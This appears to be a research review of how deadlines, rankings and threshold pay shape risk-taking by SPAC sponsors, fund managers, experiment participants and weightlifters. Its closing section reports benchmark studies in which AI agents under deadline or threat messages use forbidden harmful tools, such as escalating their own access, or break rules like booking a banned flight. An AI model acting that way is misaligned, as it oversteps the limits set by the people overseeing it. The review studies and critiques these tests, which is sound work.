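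Kiesel and colleagues note that announcement returns seem to have dropped back in the second half of 2021. Among SPACs that listed in late 2020, one that announced a deal in November 2021 had searched for longer and met a cooler market than one that announced in February 2021. Adjusting for calendar year treats the two dates alike, so some of the effect of the cooler market could be wrongly attributed to lateness.

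### The floor under the share price

Until a merger closes, the right to redeem usually stops a SPAC's shares from falling far below the roughly $10 per share held in trust. Kiesel and colleagues give this as a reason SPACs usually start to perform badly only after the merger. The floor also makes announcement returns less informative about how bad a deal is, because a deal that would make the shares worth $8 and one that would make them worth $4 may both leave the price near $10 on the day of the announcement.

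This tends to hide a late penalty. Suppose a good deal is worth $12 a share and a bad one $8, and investors can tell them apart. One in three early deals is good, but only one in six late deals is. The average early deal is worth $9.33 and the average late deal $8.67, a gap of 67 cents. With a floor at $10, the average price after the announcement is $10.67 for early deals and $10.33 for late ones, so the visible gap is only 33 cents.

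Studies of completed mergers may also miss some of the worst late deals. In Dimitrova's sample, sponsors took an average of 464 days to announce mergers that later collapsed and 389 days to announce those that were completed. If shareholders blocked the least attractive late proposals, the late mergers that were completed would be better than the typical late proposal.

### Worse than getting the money back?

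Even a sponsor faithful to shareholders would accept a less valuable merger as the deadline approached, so a better test for a conflict of interest is whether late mergers are worth less than the money in trust.

Dimitrova comes close to testing this. On the day of the shareholder vote, 43 of the 64 SPACs with price data traded below the value of the money in trust. Sponsors bought extra shares on the open market before the vote in 25 of those 43 cases, but in only 7 of the other 21. She takes this as a sign that sponsors may help bad mergers win approval, but does not report whether the 43 were mostly late deals.

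In Kiesel and colleagues' study, 18-month returns do differ between long and short searches. Shares usually trade close to or somewhat above the trust value just after an announcement, so the slower group's 32-point shortfall against the index means that its shareholders would, on average, have done better to redeem and buy the index. The same was true of the quicker group, but by a much smaller margin. This is the best evidence in the three studies that sponsors who search for a long time complete mergers they should have abandoned, though it rests on 54 deals and begins well before the deadline.

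## Comparisons across contracts: what strengthens or weakens the effect

Every sponsor in the studies of late mergers faced both a deadline and a reward for meeting it, so those studies cannot show which of the two caused the harm. Researchers can learn more by comparing people who face similar deadlines under different contracts. Most mutual fund managers, for example, are evaluated each calendar year, but only some earn a bonus for beating a benchmark. If only the managers with that bonus take more risk after June, the yearly evaluation alone cannot be the cause.

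Such comparisons can mislead because the contracts were not assigned at random. A sponsor that promises to put its own money into a merger may already have been richer or more careful than other sponsors. The comparisons are most convincing when a contract changes behaviour only in the situations where it should in theory.

### Bonuses for beating a benchmark

The manager who picks a fund's stocks does not collect its fees but has a separate pay contract with the fund company. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, cite earlier research in which more than 79% of portfolio managers had pay that depended on beating a stated benchmark, such as a share index. These managers earn more for beating it and lose nothing for falling short, so the bonus grows with

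max(0, P − B)

where P is the fund's return for the year and B is the benchmark's.

Volatility is worth most to a manager who is level with the benchmark at midyear. Suppose the manager raises the fund's tracking error from 5% to 10% for the last six months. If the fund is level, the average value of max(0, P − B) rises by 1.4 percentage points. If the fund is 10 points behind or ahead, it rises by only 0.25 points. A manager who is behind will probably fall short even with the riskier portfolio, and one who is ahead is likely to get a bonus anyway and has about as much to lose as to gain.

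Lee and colleagues tested this on 3,265 US equity funds, using data from 2000 to 2013. The closer a fund was to its benchmark at midyear, the more its volatility rose from the first half of the year to the second. They then used the funds' pay disclosures to compare managers' contracts. Managers with a clear benchmark in their contracts shifted risk the most, and managers without performance pay showed no sign of shifting it. Managers who owned more of their own fund also shifted risk less.

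The effect remained after Lee and colleagues corrected for autocorrelation and sorting bias, which had undermined earlier tests. It also appeared when they measured risk from the funds' holdings, but it disappeared when they assigned each fund a benchmark at random.

Distance from the benchmark may also help explain why studies of trailing funds disagree. A fund near the bottom of its ranking is often far below its benchmark, where extra volatility adds little to the manager's bonus. The manager of a fund slightly ahead of its benchmark has almost as much reason to gamble as the manager of one slightly behind. Once Lee and colleagues accounted for distance from the benchmark, the incentive to attract new money no longer predicted changes in risk. On this evidence, managers respond much more to the point at which their bonus begins than to being behind other funds.

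Lee and colleagues call the effect of the contracts causal because they also matched funds that had performance pay with similar funds that did not. But matching removes only the differences that researchers can observe. Companies that don't pay for performance may also supervise their managers more closely or hire more cautious ones.

### Fear of losing the job

A manager may care more about avoiding dismissal than about earning a bonus. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) compared years in which managers' jobs were more and less secure. Trailing managers cut their risk relative to the leaders when fear of dismissal outweighed hope of a bonus, and raised it when their jobs were safer. An average over many years could therefore be close to zero even if managers responded strongly every year.

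The bonus effect was steadier. Lee and colleagues still found it when they left out any single year, and in each of four shorter periods. Funds with extremely poor results were an exception to the main pattern because they raised risk despite being far from the benchmark. Lee and colleagues suggest that their managers are trying to save jobs they are close to losing.

### Losses that carry over

Hedge funds, which are private funds for wealthy investors and institutions, usually pay their managers a share of the gains, called a performance fee. Many also have a high-water mark, the highest value the fund has reached at the end of an earlier fee period. Managers earn the performance fee only on gains above that mark, so they must recover past losses before earning it again.

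Suppose a fund begins the year at $100, which is also its high-water mark, and has fallen to $95 by June. The manager takes 20% of gains. For the rest of the year, the manager can hold steady or take a gamble that wins or loses $10 with even odds. If the fund survives, it will gain $20 next year. The table shows the manager's total fees over the two years:

| | Hold steady | Gamble, on average | Gain from gambling |
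|---|---|---|---|
| No high-water mark | $4.00 | $4.50 | $0.50 |
| High-water mark | $3.00 | $3.00 | None |
| Fund closes in December, with or without a mark | Nothing | $0.50 | $0.50 |

With a high-water mark, the fund has to make up the extra loss from a failed gamble before the manager can earn another performance fee. Without one, the gamble costs the manager nothing, because next year's fee is calculated from the new, lower value. The mark restrains only managers who expect to be there next year.

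Aragon and Nanda (2012), in *Tournament behavior in hedge funds*, found that hedge fund managers were less likely to raise risk after poor results if their pay depended on a high-water mark, if their fund was in little immediate danger of closing, or if they had a lot of their own money in the fund. Managers choose many of these terms themselves, and a cautious manager may be more willing to accept a high-water mark or invest alongside clients, so the terms may not explain all of the difference.

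A SPAC sponsor in its last month is in much the same position as the manager whose fund is about to close, unless it hopes to launch another SPAC. *Performance Persistence of Repeat SPAC Sponsors* (2025) reports that sponsors of better-performing SPACs are more likely to raise another, and on terms more favourable to the sponsor. That prospect probably has less influence on first-time sponsors who enter during a boom, since they are less likely to raise another SPAC.

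### Six clauses in SPAC contracts

SPACs allow contracts to be compared under a much stricter deadline. Leal and colleagues read the prospectuses of 625 SPACs that completed mergers and recorded six types of clause. They focused on the prospectus because investors and sponsors know its terms throughout the search for a merger target, although sponsors sometimes accept similar terms later, while negotiating a merger.

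| Clause | What it does | Share of SPACs |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant lockup | Stops holders from using their warrants for a period after the merger, almost always 30 days | 85% |
| Share lockup of at least a year | Stops the sponsor from selling its shares, often with early release if the price stays above $12 | 78% |
| Anti-dilution | Lowers the warrants' $11.50 exercise price if the SPAC issues many new shares cheaply, typically below $9.20 | 65% |
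| Make-whole | Lets the company call in the warrants in exchange for a set number of shares when the share price is between $10 and $18 | 34% |
| Forward purchase | Commits the sponsor to buy a set number of shares at $10 each when the merger closes | 14% |
| Earnout forfeiture | Takes some of the sponsor's shares away if the merged company misses a target | 4% |

The lockup on the sponsor's shares, the earnout and the forward purchase are meant to tie the sponsor's reward more closely to the merged company's performance. The make-whole clause limits the value of warrants, so shareholders who also hold warrants have less reason to approve a bad merger.

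A forward purchase has the most direct effect on the sponsor. If the merged company's shares will settle at $4, the sponsor of a $200 million SPAC normally still gains $20 million from its 5 million promote shares. If it has also promised to buy 5 million shares at $10, it loses $30 million on those, so it would be $10 million better off letting the SPAC liquidate. With this commitment, it breaks even at a share price of $5. A promise to buy 20 million shares would raise the break-even price to $8.

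The number of clauses seems to matter for late mergers. Leal and colleagues estimate that the three-day announcement return was 10.9 percentage points lower for a late merger with none of the six clauses than for an earlier one. Each clause reduced the gap by about 2.2 points, so it was about 4 points with three clauses and close to zero with five. Among earlier mergers, the number of clauses made no clear difference. This favours the incentive explanation, because if sponsors with more clauses were simply better at their work, their early deals should have been better too.

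SPACs with more clauses also rushed less at the end. The estimated merger rate was about five times as high after 90% of the time had passed as after 45% in SPACs with up to two clauses, and about three times as high in those with three or more. These estimates use only completed mergers, so the rate has to rise towards the end in both groups, but the difference between the groups is still informative.

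Profits after the merger are less reliable evidence. Each additional clause was associated with a return on assets about 19 percentage points higher in the first year after a late merger (an imprecise estimate) and about 21 points higher in the second. The abstract of the March 2026 version gives 19% as the shortfall for late mergers without clauses, but the results show it as the gain from each additional clause. An earlier abstract by Leal and colleagues put the shortfall at 30%. Many of these companies are young and own few assets, so a modest dollar loss can be a very large percentage of their assets.

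### The search for the best combination

Leal and colleagues then looked for the clauses responsible. No single clause had a statistically significant effect, but two pairs and five groups of three did, all of which included a forward purchase. The best combination was forward purchase, make-whole and anti-dilution. It raised the announcement returns of late mergers by 9.5 points over three days and 11.0 points over seven, which was more than the penalty for being late. Over 21 days, the estimate fell to 5.4 points and was no longer significant. The combination had no significant effect on earlier mergers.

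Six clauses give 41 possible sets of one, two or three. Three pairs have no estimate, apparently because no late SPAC had both clauses. Excluding those pairs and the groups of three that contain them leaves about 29 sets to test. If no set had any effect, we would still expect one or two to pass the usual 5% test by chance. Leal and colleagues report that seven passed, but they report no correction for the number of tests. The simplest correction would lower the threshold to about 0.2% (5% divided by 29), and none of the seven passed even a 1% test.

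That correction is too strict for sets that overlap this much, but the overlap also means that the seven results are not separate pieces of evidence. Adding a warrant lockup to forward purchase and anti-dilution clauses leaves the estimate and its margin of error unchanged, probably because the same SPACs have all three. The same happens when either kind of lockup is added to forward purchase and make-whole clauses.

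These results must rest on very few SPACs. Only about 40 mergers count as late. If forward purchases were as common among them as in the whole sample, about six had one, and fewer had the full combination, so one or two popular announcements could have produced much of the effect.

The explanation for anti-dilution clauses is also weak. Leal and colleagues acknowledge that a lower exercise price makes warrants more valuable. If the clause works by limiting the warrants' value, it should do the opposite. They suggest that the clause may help in other ways, but a brief search found no completed deal in which it had taken effect.

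Forward purchases remain the most plausible of the six, since they make the sponsor lose money on a bad deal. *SPAC IPOs and Sponsor Network Centrality* (2025) provides some indirect support. It finds that sponsors well connected in private equity produced better-performing companies, especially when the sponsors had more of their own wealth at stake. But a forward purchase also guarantees cash for the merger, which is useful late in a SPAC's life even if it doesn't change how the sponsor chooses a target.

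### How far could better terms help?

Feng, Nohel and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentives of SPAC Sponsors*, tried to measure the conflict of interest itself. In their model, sponsors differ in how much they care about shareholders. Leaving aside money from outside investors, a sponsor's gain from a merger is

gain = mp + (1 − ℓ) × s × (p − 10)

where m is the number of promote shares, s is the number of public shares that investors do not redeem, and p is the share price after the merger. The value of ℓ runs from 0, for a sponsor who feels shareholders' losses as its own, to 1, for a sponsor who ignores them.

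In the $200 million SPAC, with no redemptions, a sponsor with ℓ = 1 gains from a merger at any share price, while one with ℓ = 0.5 gains only above $6.67. Even a sponsor with ℓ = 0 gains at any price above $8, because its promote shares cost it almost nothing. In this formula, promising to buy 5 million shares at $10 has the same effect as caring a quarter as much about shareholders' gains and losses as about one's own.

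Because nobody can observe ℓ directly, Feng, Nohel and colleagues estimated how it varies across 344 SPACs that merged by March 2022, partly from how much of the promote each sponsor gave up. The estimates fit a uniform distribution, in which a sponsor is equally likely to fall anywhere between complete concern and complete indifference. In their simulation of 1,000 deals, shareholders' expected returns were 19 percentage points lower with the least caring fifth of sponsors than with the most caring fifth.

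The simulations also tested changes to the contract:

| Change | Effect on shareholders' average return |
|---|---|
| Tie another 10% of the promote to a share price of $12.50 within three months | Up 1.8 points |
| Issue 10% fewer warrants | Up 0.28 points |
| Help investors draw the right conclusions from the deal's terms | Up 7.45 points |

The price target does more to reduce the sponsor's incentive to close a bad deal when the time limit is three months rather than five years. With five years to reach $12.50, a promote share otherwise worth $10 would be worth $8.98, so the sponsor would have almost as much reason to close a bad deal as without the target. With three months, the share would be worth $3.00. Tying the whole promote to the three-month target reduced the gap between the most and least caring sponsors from about 20 points to 5.

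Reducing the number of warrants slightly widened that gap. Warrants dilute shareholders only when the share price goes above $11.50, so removing them helps most in good deals. Leal and colleagues expect limits on warrants to do more, because they think warrants persuade shareholders to approve bad mergers. But investors can sell shares and warrants separately, and Feng, Nohel and colleagues cite evidence that different people often own the two by the time of redemption. A shareholder without warrants has no reason to approve a bad merger to protect the warrants' value.

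These predictions come from a model that leaves out the sponsor's decision to launch a SPAC, and some sponsors might not launch one on the stricter terms. The model also does not include the passage of time. Feng, Nohel and colleagues treat time pressure as one of several possible reasons for a high ℓ, so the 19-point difference measures the conflict over pay in general, and deadlines may account for only part of it.

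### SPACs in South Korea

If contract terms matter more than the deadline, SPACs should do better where sponsors have better contracts. Chiang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *De-SPAC performance under better aligned sponsor contracts*, found this in South Korea, where they judge sponsors' interests to be closer to those of investors. After a merger, Korean share prices tended to stay above the SPAC's original offer price, while American ones generally fell below it. Average long-run returns in Korea were positive or at least not negative. The working-paper version adds that fewer Korean shareholders redeemed their shares.

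Korean SPACs also have a deadline, so a deadline alone doesn't guarantee bad mergers, but theirs is longer. The Asia Business Daily's *SPAC Market Shaken by Preference for Direct Listings* describes a three-year limit and says SPACs must file for a merger six months before it ends. A Korean sponsor may therefore feel less pressure at any given point in its search, whatever its other contract terms.

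The countries' SPACs also differ in size. The first Korean SPAC raised about $90 million in 2010 and liquidated three years later without a merger. Later ones were much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Why are SPACs unpopular in Korea?* (2021), while the American SPACs in Leal and colleagues' sample raised an average of $230 million. Small SPACs may buy different kinds of companies and attract different investors. Leal and colleagues also cite research on 24 Italian SPACs, which did much better than American ones, although their long-term returns were poor. Some of the contrast may therefore come from unusually bad results in the United States.

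Not all Korean mergers have done well. In 2023, The Asia Business Daily's *Among 17 Spec Merged Listed Companies, Only 2 See Stock Price Rise* reported that shares in 15 of 17 merged companies had not risen since listing, and some had fallen by more than 60%. The two accounts measure from different starting points, though. Suppose a SPAC sold a share at 10, and the share closed at 20 on the day the merged company listed and now trades at 12. It has lost 40% by the newspaper's measure but is still above its original price.

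More Korean SPACs have recently ended without a merger. The Asia Business Daily reports that the success rate fell from 68.0% in 2024 to 38.5% in 2025, as private companies chose to list directly. Better-aligned sponsors should be more willing to give up when good targets are scarce, and the decline is consistent with that. But the rate could also have fallen if sponsors were willing to merge with almost any company and couldn't find one that agreed.

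### Moving the deadline

Sponsors can also extend the deadline. Many prospectuses allow automatic extensions. Otherwise the sponsor needs a shareholder vote, which gives investors another chance to redeem their shares, and the sponsor often pays them a few cents a share to stay.

This payment is small compared with the promote. At 5 cents a share, the sponsor of the $200 million SPAC would pay $1 million. If even a poor merger would make the promote worth $20 million, an extension is worth buying whenever it gives the sponsor more than a one-in-twenty chance of completing a merger.

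The redemptions can do more damage. Before the vote, the SPAC has $200 million in trust and 25 million shares, including the promote, or $8 in cash per share. If investors redeem 15 million shares, $50 million remains for 10 million shares, or $5 per share. Unless the sponsor gives up some of the promote, the remaining shareholders bear much more of its cost. The SPAC also has less money to offer a target, so the best companies may lose interest. An extended SPAC could produce a worse result for shareholders even if its sponsor were just as selective.

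The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have long required listed SPACs to complete a merger within three years of their IPO. A SPAC that starts with two years can therefore extend its deadline by at most one year while keeping its listing.

In theory, extending the deadline should make a sponsor more selective for a while. In the search example with one target a month, a sponsor with one month left accepts any merger worth more than −0.33 to shareholders, even though liquidation would be worth 0. If it gains another six months, its threshold rises to 0.56, but falls back to −0.33 six months later if no merger has closed. The extension gives the sponsor more chances to find a good target while it is still selective, but it doesn't remove the incentive to accept a bad one at the end.

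The evidence on SPAC returns does not show whether extended deals turn out better. Leal and colleagues count permitted extensions as part of a SPAC's maximum life, so they do not compare SPACs that extended with SPACs that kept to their original date. A simple comparison would also be misleading, because SPACs that need more time have often struggled to find a good target. A better test would compare SPACs that were equally far from a deal at their original deadline, some of which won an extension while others narrowly failed to.

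## Experiments and sporting contests: the effect of being behind

Fund managers and SPAC sponsors choose their own contracts, and researchers can only estimate how much risk they took. In a laboratory, the researcher decides who sees a ranking, what each result pays and which bets are available, and then records every bet. Some sports come close to this. In weightlifting, for example, everyone can see an athlete's rank and remaining attempts, and the athlete has to announce each weight before lifting it, which shows the size of the gamble. In both settings the risk is one the person chose, whereas a fund's volatility can rise simply because its stocks become riskier.

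People in these settings mostly gamble with their own reward, so the studies can show whether being behind makes someone take more risk, but not whether they would do the same when others bear part of the loss.

### Showing professionals their rank

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, came closest to recreating a fund ranking. In their first experiment, 252 finance professionals who regularly make investment decisions each managed a small portfolio for eight periods, choosing in each period how much of their wealth to put into a risky asset. The most detailed figures are in an earlier version of the paper, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), which had 204 professionals in groups of six. The risky asset returned an average of 3.6% a period, with a standard deviation of 15.9%, and the safe asset always returned 1.5%. Participants could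 borrow to invest up to 200% of their wealth in the risky asset.

Each group played one of three versions:

- **Baseline:** pay depended on final wealth, and participants learned nothing about the others.
- **Ranking:** pay was the same, but after each period participants saw an anonymous table of everyone's wealth and rank.
- **Tournament:** participants saw the same table, and rank decided their pay. The top three shared the group's total wealth (a half, a third and a sixth), and the bottom three got nothing.

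| Version | Average share in the risky asset | Change for each place further down the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.8% | −2.8 points (not statistically significant) |
| Ranking | 104.1% | +5.7 points |
| Tournament | 110.8% | +7.8 points |

Professionals in first place put about 95% of their wealth into the risky asset whether or not they could see the ranking. Those in the bottom three put in 116–120% when they could see it, about 30 percentage points more than professionals in the same places who could not.

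An unpaid ranking was therefore enough to affect professionals' risk-taking. Paying them by rank raised the average by another 6.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kirchler and colleagues attribute the effect of the unpaid ranking to a desire for a positive self-image, since nobody else would learn who had come last. In the published results, an unpaid ranking did not affect risk-taking among the 432 students who played for a third of the stakes, but trailing students did take more risk when rank decided their pay.

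The baseline group had only 48 professionals, but later experiments brought the total to 657. Kirchler and colleagues found the same effect of rank when they replaced the investment task with abstract lotteries.

Moving from 95% to 118% in the risky asset raises the expected return from 3.5% to 4.0% a period and the standard deviation from 15.1% to 18.8%, a trade some clients would accept. The experiment shows that trailing professionals want more risk when it raises the expected return. It does not show that they would accept a gamble with a lower average return to catch up.

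Being behind also usually means having less money, which may itself change people's choices. Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2024), in *Skill, effort, luck*, gave people money according to their rank. Those ranked last took more risk than those ranked first, by 11.3 percentage points when luck decided the ranking and by 17.6 when skill or effort did. In another version of the experiment, where money did not depend on rank, they found that the differences came mainly from the money. The professionals studied by Kirchler and colleagues also took more risk after losing money, even without a ranking, but rank still had an effect after the researchers adjusted for this.

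### Weightlifters just behind the leader

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Athletes get three attempts at each of two lifts, and their score is the sum of the heaviest weight they successfully lift in each. Choosing a heavier weight is riskier because the lift is more likely to fail, but it earns more if it succeeds. Genakos and Pagliero compared each athlete's choices at different ranks within the same competition, so differences in strength between athletes can't explain the results.

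Athletes took the most risk when they were in sixth place, announcing at least 1.8 kg more than when they were in first, or about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Simpler estimates give a difference of about 0.9 kg but show the same pattern. Below sixth place the extra weight shrank, and below about seventeenth athletes took no more risk than the leader.

Athletes seem to have been responding to what they could win. The largest differences between neighbouring places separated first from second and third from fourth, where the medals stop. Athletes also announced 1.2 kg more when the rival ahead was close and the one behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the reverse was true. Similarly, in Liu's Hail Mary model, a competitor gambles while the gap is small enough to close and gives up when it is too large.

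This pattern could mislead researchers who split a ranking in half, as Brown and colleagues did with mutual funds. In a field of 20 lifters, the simpler estimates imply that the top ten take slightly more risk on average than the bottom ten, because those just behind the leader take the most. A researcher who saw only the two averages would conclude that being behind makes athletes cautious.

Each additional kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the extra 1.8 kg lowered it by only about two points. At any given weight, athletes were about 10 points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to the pressure of leading. Trailing athletes therefore completed more of their lifts even though they tried heavier weights. Genakos and Pagliero do not estimate whether the heavier attempts won trailing athletes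 more medals.

### The last attempt

Genakos and Pagliero give one average effect for all attempts, so their results don't show whether athletes gamble more as they run out of attempts. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, estimated effects separately for the second attempt and the third, which is the last. They used about 247,000 entries in amateur bench press competitions without prize money.

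They measured how far a lifter's best result so far was below the weight that the rival ranked just above was expected to try. For each extra kilogram of this gap, lifters added 0.45 kg to their second attempt and 0.41 kg to their third and last. Pressure from the rival ranked just below had a much smaller effect, which also weakened, from 0.11 kg on the second attempt to 0.06 kg on the third. On this evidence, having only one attempt left does not make lifters respond more strongly to being behind.

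All lifters' attempts get harder as they go, because they start with a weight they expect to manage, so that they have a result, and then build up from there. In the largest equipment category, 86% of first attempts succeeded, 72% of second attempts and 40% of third attempts. This decline comes from how lifters plan their attempts, not from desperation.

On the last attempt, lifters whose announced weight would put them past the rival ahead were 3 to 4 percentage points less likely to succeed, after adjusting for how ambitious the weight was. Responding to rivals still seems to have helped most of them. When Nishihata and Otani simulated competitions without pressure from rivals, most lifters chose lighter weights and lifted less on average, although some did better. But the simulation depends on comparisons between different lifters, and those who enter tougher contests may be more ambitious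 to begin with.

Professional soccer provides some evidence against the idea that competitors gamble when they are behind near the end. *Leading effect vs risk taking in dynamic tournaments* examined two-game contests in which chance determined which team had the advantage in each game. A team that is behind in the second game has little to lose, yet the study found that being behind had a negligible effect on risk-taking. However, a change in risk-taking is harder to detect in soccer than in weightlifting, where athletes announce the weight they will attempt.

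### Falling behind in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to play a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Language models have since played the same race.

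Unsafe choices could cost the winner everything earned in the race. The chance of this setback was

chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers faced no setback, so a player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe without risk.

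Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the share of Unsafe choices was 56% in both groups. They also expected willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task to predict Unsafe choices, and it didn't. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

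They then looked for other explanations in the 2,888 choices made after the first round. This analysis was exploratory, chosen after the original predictions had failed, so its results need confirmation in a new experiment. The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous choice. For a player who had just chosen Safe and had an even chance of choosing Unsafe next, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised that chance to about 65%.

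The evidence that being behind makes players take more risk is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, being behind had a negative estimated effect on choosing Unsafe. In a simpler model that did not separate these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

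Position is also hard to separate from temperament in this game. Only Unsafe choices create a lead, so a player who is one step behind has chosen Unsafe exactly two fewer times than the opponent. Players who are behind tend to be the more cautious ones, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. A future version of the game could move some players back at random.

The race also had no known deadline. It lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth and each later round it had a 20% chance of ending. Before learning whether it would continue, players at each of those points could expect four more rounds on average. Any effect of position in this experiment therefore arose without a known date by which players had to catch up.

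### Being behind, short of time or paid all or nothing

A trailing fund manager in December and a SPAC sponsor in its last month may each be behind, short of time and facing a reward that depends on crossing a threshold. Market data mix these three causes together. The experiments and sports separate them to different degrees:

| Study | Being behind | Little time left | All-or-nothing payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
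| Kirchler and colleagues | Isolated by showing the ranking to only some groups | Eight periods for everyone, with no comparison of early and late ones | Partly isolated by paying the bottom half nothing in some groups |
| Genakos and Pagliero | Isolated fairly well by following each athlete | Not separated | Suggested by the jump in risk just below the medals |
| Nishihata and Otani | Measured by comparing different lifters | Second attempt compared with the last | Not varied |
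| Fernández Domingos and Han | Mixed with players' earlier choices | No known deadline | Same large prize for every winner |

The strongest evidence is that being behind increases risk-taking. In the experiment, professionals took more risk when they knew they were behind, and neither a deadline effect nor a prize is needed to explain the difference between the groups. Trailing funds as a group have not become more volatile late in the year in recent decades, even though their managers see rankings all the time. This may be because nobody in the experiment could lose a job by finishing last.

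The evidence on payoffs is more mixed. Paying by rank made trailing students take more risk but had little further effect on professionals, who already responded to the ranking. The tournament was not strictly all-or-nothing, because third place earned a sixth of the pot. None of these studies compares a reward for reaching a fixed target with one that also pays for a near miss, the comparison most relevant to a SPAC sponsor.

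Time is the least tested of the three. The comparison of second and third attempts comes closest to testing it, but lifters on their last attempt are also more tired and usually have a successful lift already. Cox and Oaxaca's job-search experiment followed people as their time ran out, but it tested whether they accepted worse offers, not whether they took more risk.

Time pressure may also matter only in combination with the other two causes, since only someone who is behind and has a target to reach has a reason to gamble to catch up. Someone whose pay rises evenly with the result has no such reason to gamble in the final period. An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same shortfall, randomly varying how many periods they have left, and paying half of the participants only for reaching the target and the other half in proportion to their results. To test risk-shifting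 as well, the experiment would have to make someone else bear part of the losses.

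## Tests of AI agents under deadlines and shrinking budgets

Most tests of AI agents under pressure measure whether an agent will break a rule to finish its task. This is closer to lowering standards than to risk-shifting, because the agent accepts a method it would otherwise have rejected. Researchers usually apply the pressure through text, such as a statement that the deadline is an hour away or that the agent will be replaced if it fails, but the agent collects no bonus and loses no job. It may respond differently to a reward it has only read about than to one it learned to pursue in training.

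### When the safe tool never works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models tasks that either a safe tool or a harmful one could in principle complete. In one task, an agent that needs to read a log can request access in the approved way or forcibly increase its own access rights. The agent's instructions name the harmful tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would do. But the safe tool always returns an error attributed to the system behind it, so the agent cannot fix the problem. Both tools are simulated, so neither does real harm.

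The agent first works without pressure, then receives up to 12 increasingly insistent messages urging it to finish. The senders range from automated systems to senior executives. One set of messages is about time, with deadlines that shrink from more than six months to less than an hour. The other five are about money, scarce resources, threats to the agent itself, offers of power, and weak oversight. The 979 scenarios and six kinds of pressure make 5,874 tests. Each test ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or the messages run out.

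The table shows how often some of the models had used the harmful tool:

| Model | Before any pressure | By the end, all six kinds | By the end, time pressure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |

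Time pressure was about as effective as the other kinds of pressure, whose rates ranged from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for money. The time result does not isolate the effect of a deadline, because the time-pressure messages also describe closer monitoring and growing losses from delay.

The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% may overstate the effect of pressure, because a test counts towards the rate if the agent uses the harmful tool even once. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of using it at each of the 13 steps, regardless of the messages it receives. It will have used the tool in 5% of tests before the pressure starts and in 49% by the end. An increase caused by spending more steps with a broken safe tool can therefore look like a response to pressure.

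The step-by-step results, which pool all six kinds of pressure, show misuse falling rather than rising toward the end. Of the tests still running, about 13% ended in misuse after the first message and about 1% after the last. Part of this decline is a selection effect, because the tasks most likely to lead to misuse had already ended. GPT-4o's misuse tended to come later, with more than half of it after the fourth message.

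The messages seem to have some effect. More than 90% of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after a new message, not later in the same step. But an agent that gives up at one step acts again only when the next message arrives, and GPT-4o gave up at about half of the steps, so some of the misuse would have followed a message regardless of what the message said.

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the misuse. Average misuse rose from 46.9% to 64.2% when the tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though the warnings stayed the same.

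An agent in these tests, like a SPAC sponsor in its last month, can either do something harmful or end with nothing, and the right choice is to stop. The tests do not show whether an agent would take a harmful shortcut if a slower, safe method could still succeed.

### Urgent tasks with no permitted solution

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, put agents in a similar situation. They adapted three existing sets of tasks (travel planning, web browsing and software tool use) and added a medical scenario. In one travel task, the user urgently needs to be in Tokyo by 9 a.m., but a rule forbids flying. The agent searches the rail routes and finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late. It then books a flight, calling it an exception.

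Compliance was measured as the average share of rules the agent satisfied at each step. The success rate was how often the agent either reached the goal, even by breaking a rule, or correctly explained that the task was impossible.

| Model | Compliance, low pressure | Compliance, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
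| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents knowingly give up safety to succeed. GPT-4o fits that description, since it broke more rules and reached its goal more often. But three of the five models broke more rules and succeeded less often, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose compliance fell furthest. These models may simply have coped worse with harder tasks. In an earlier trial, compliance also fell when tasks ran past 50 steps or tools became unreliable, even without urgent messages.

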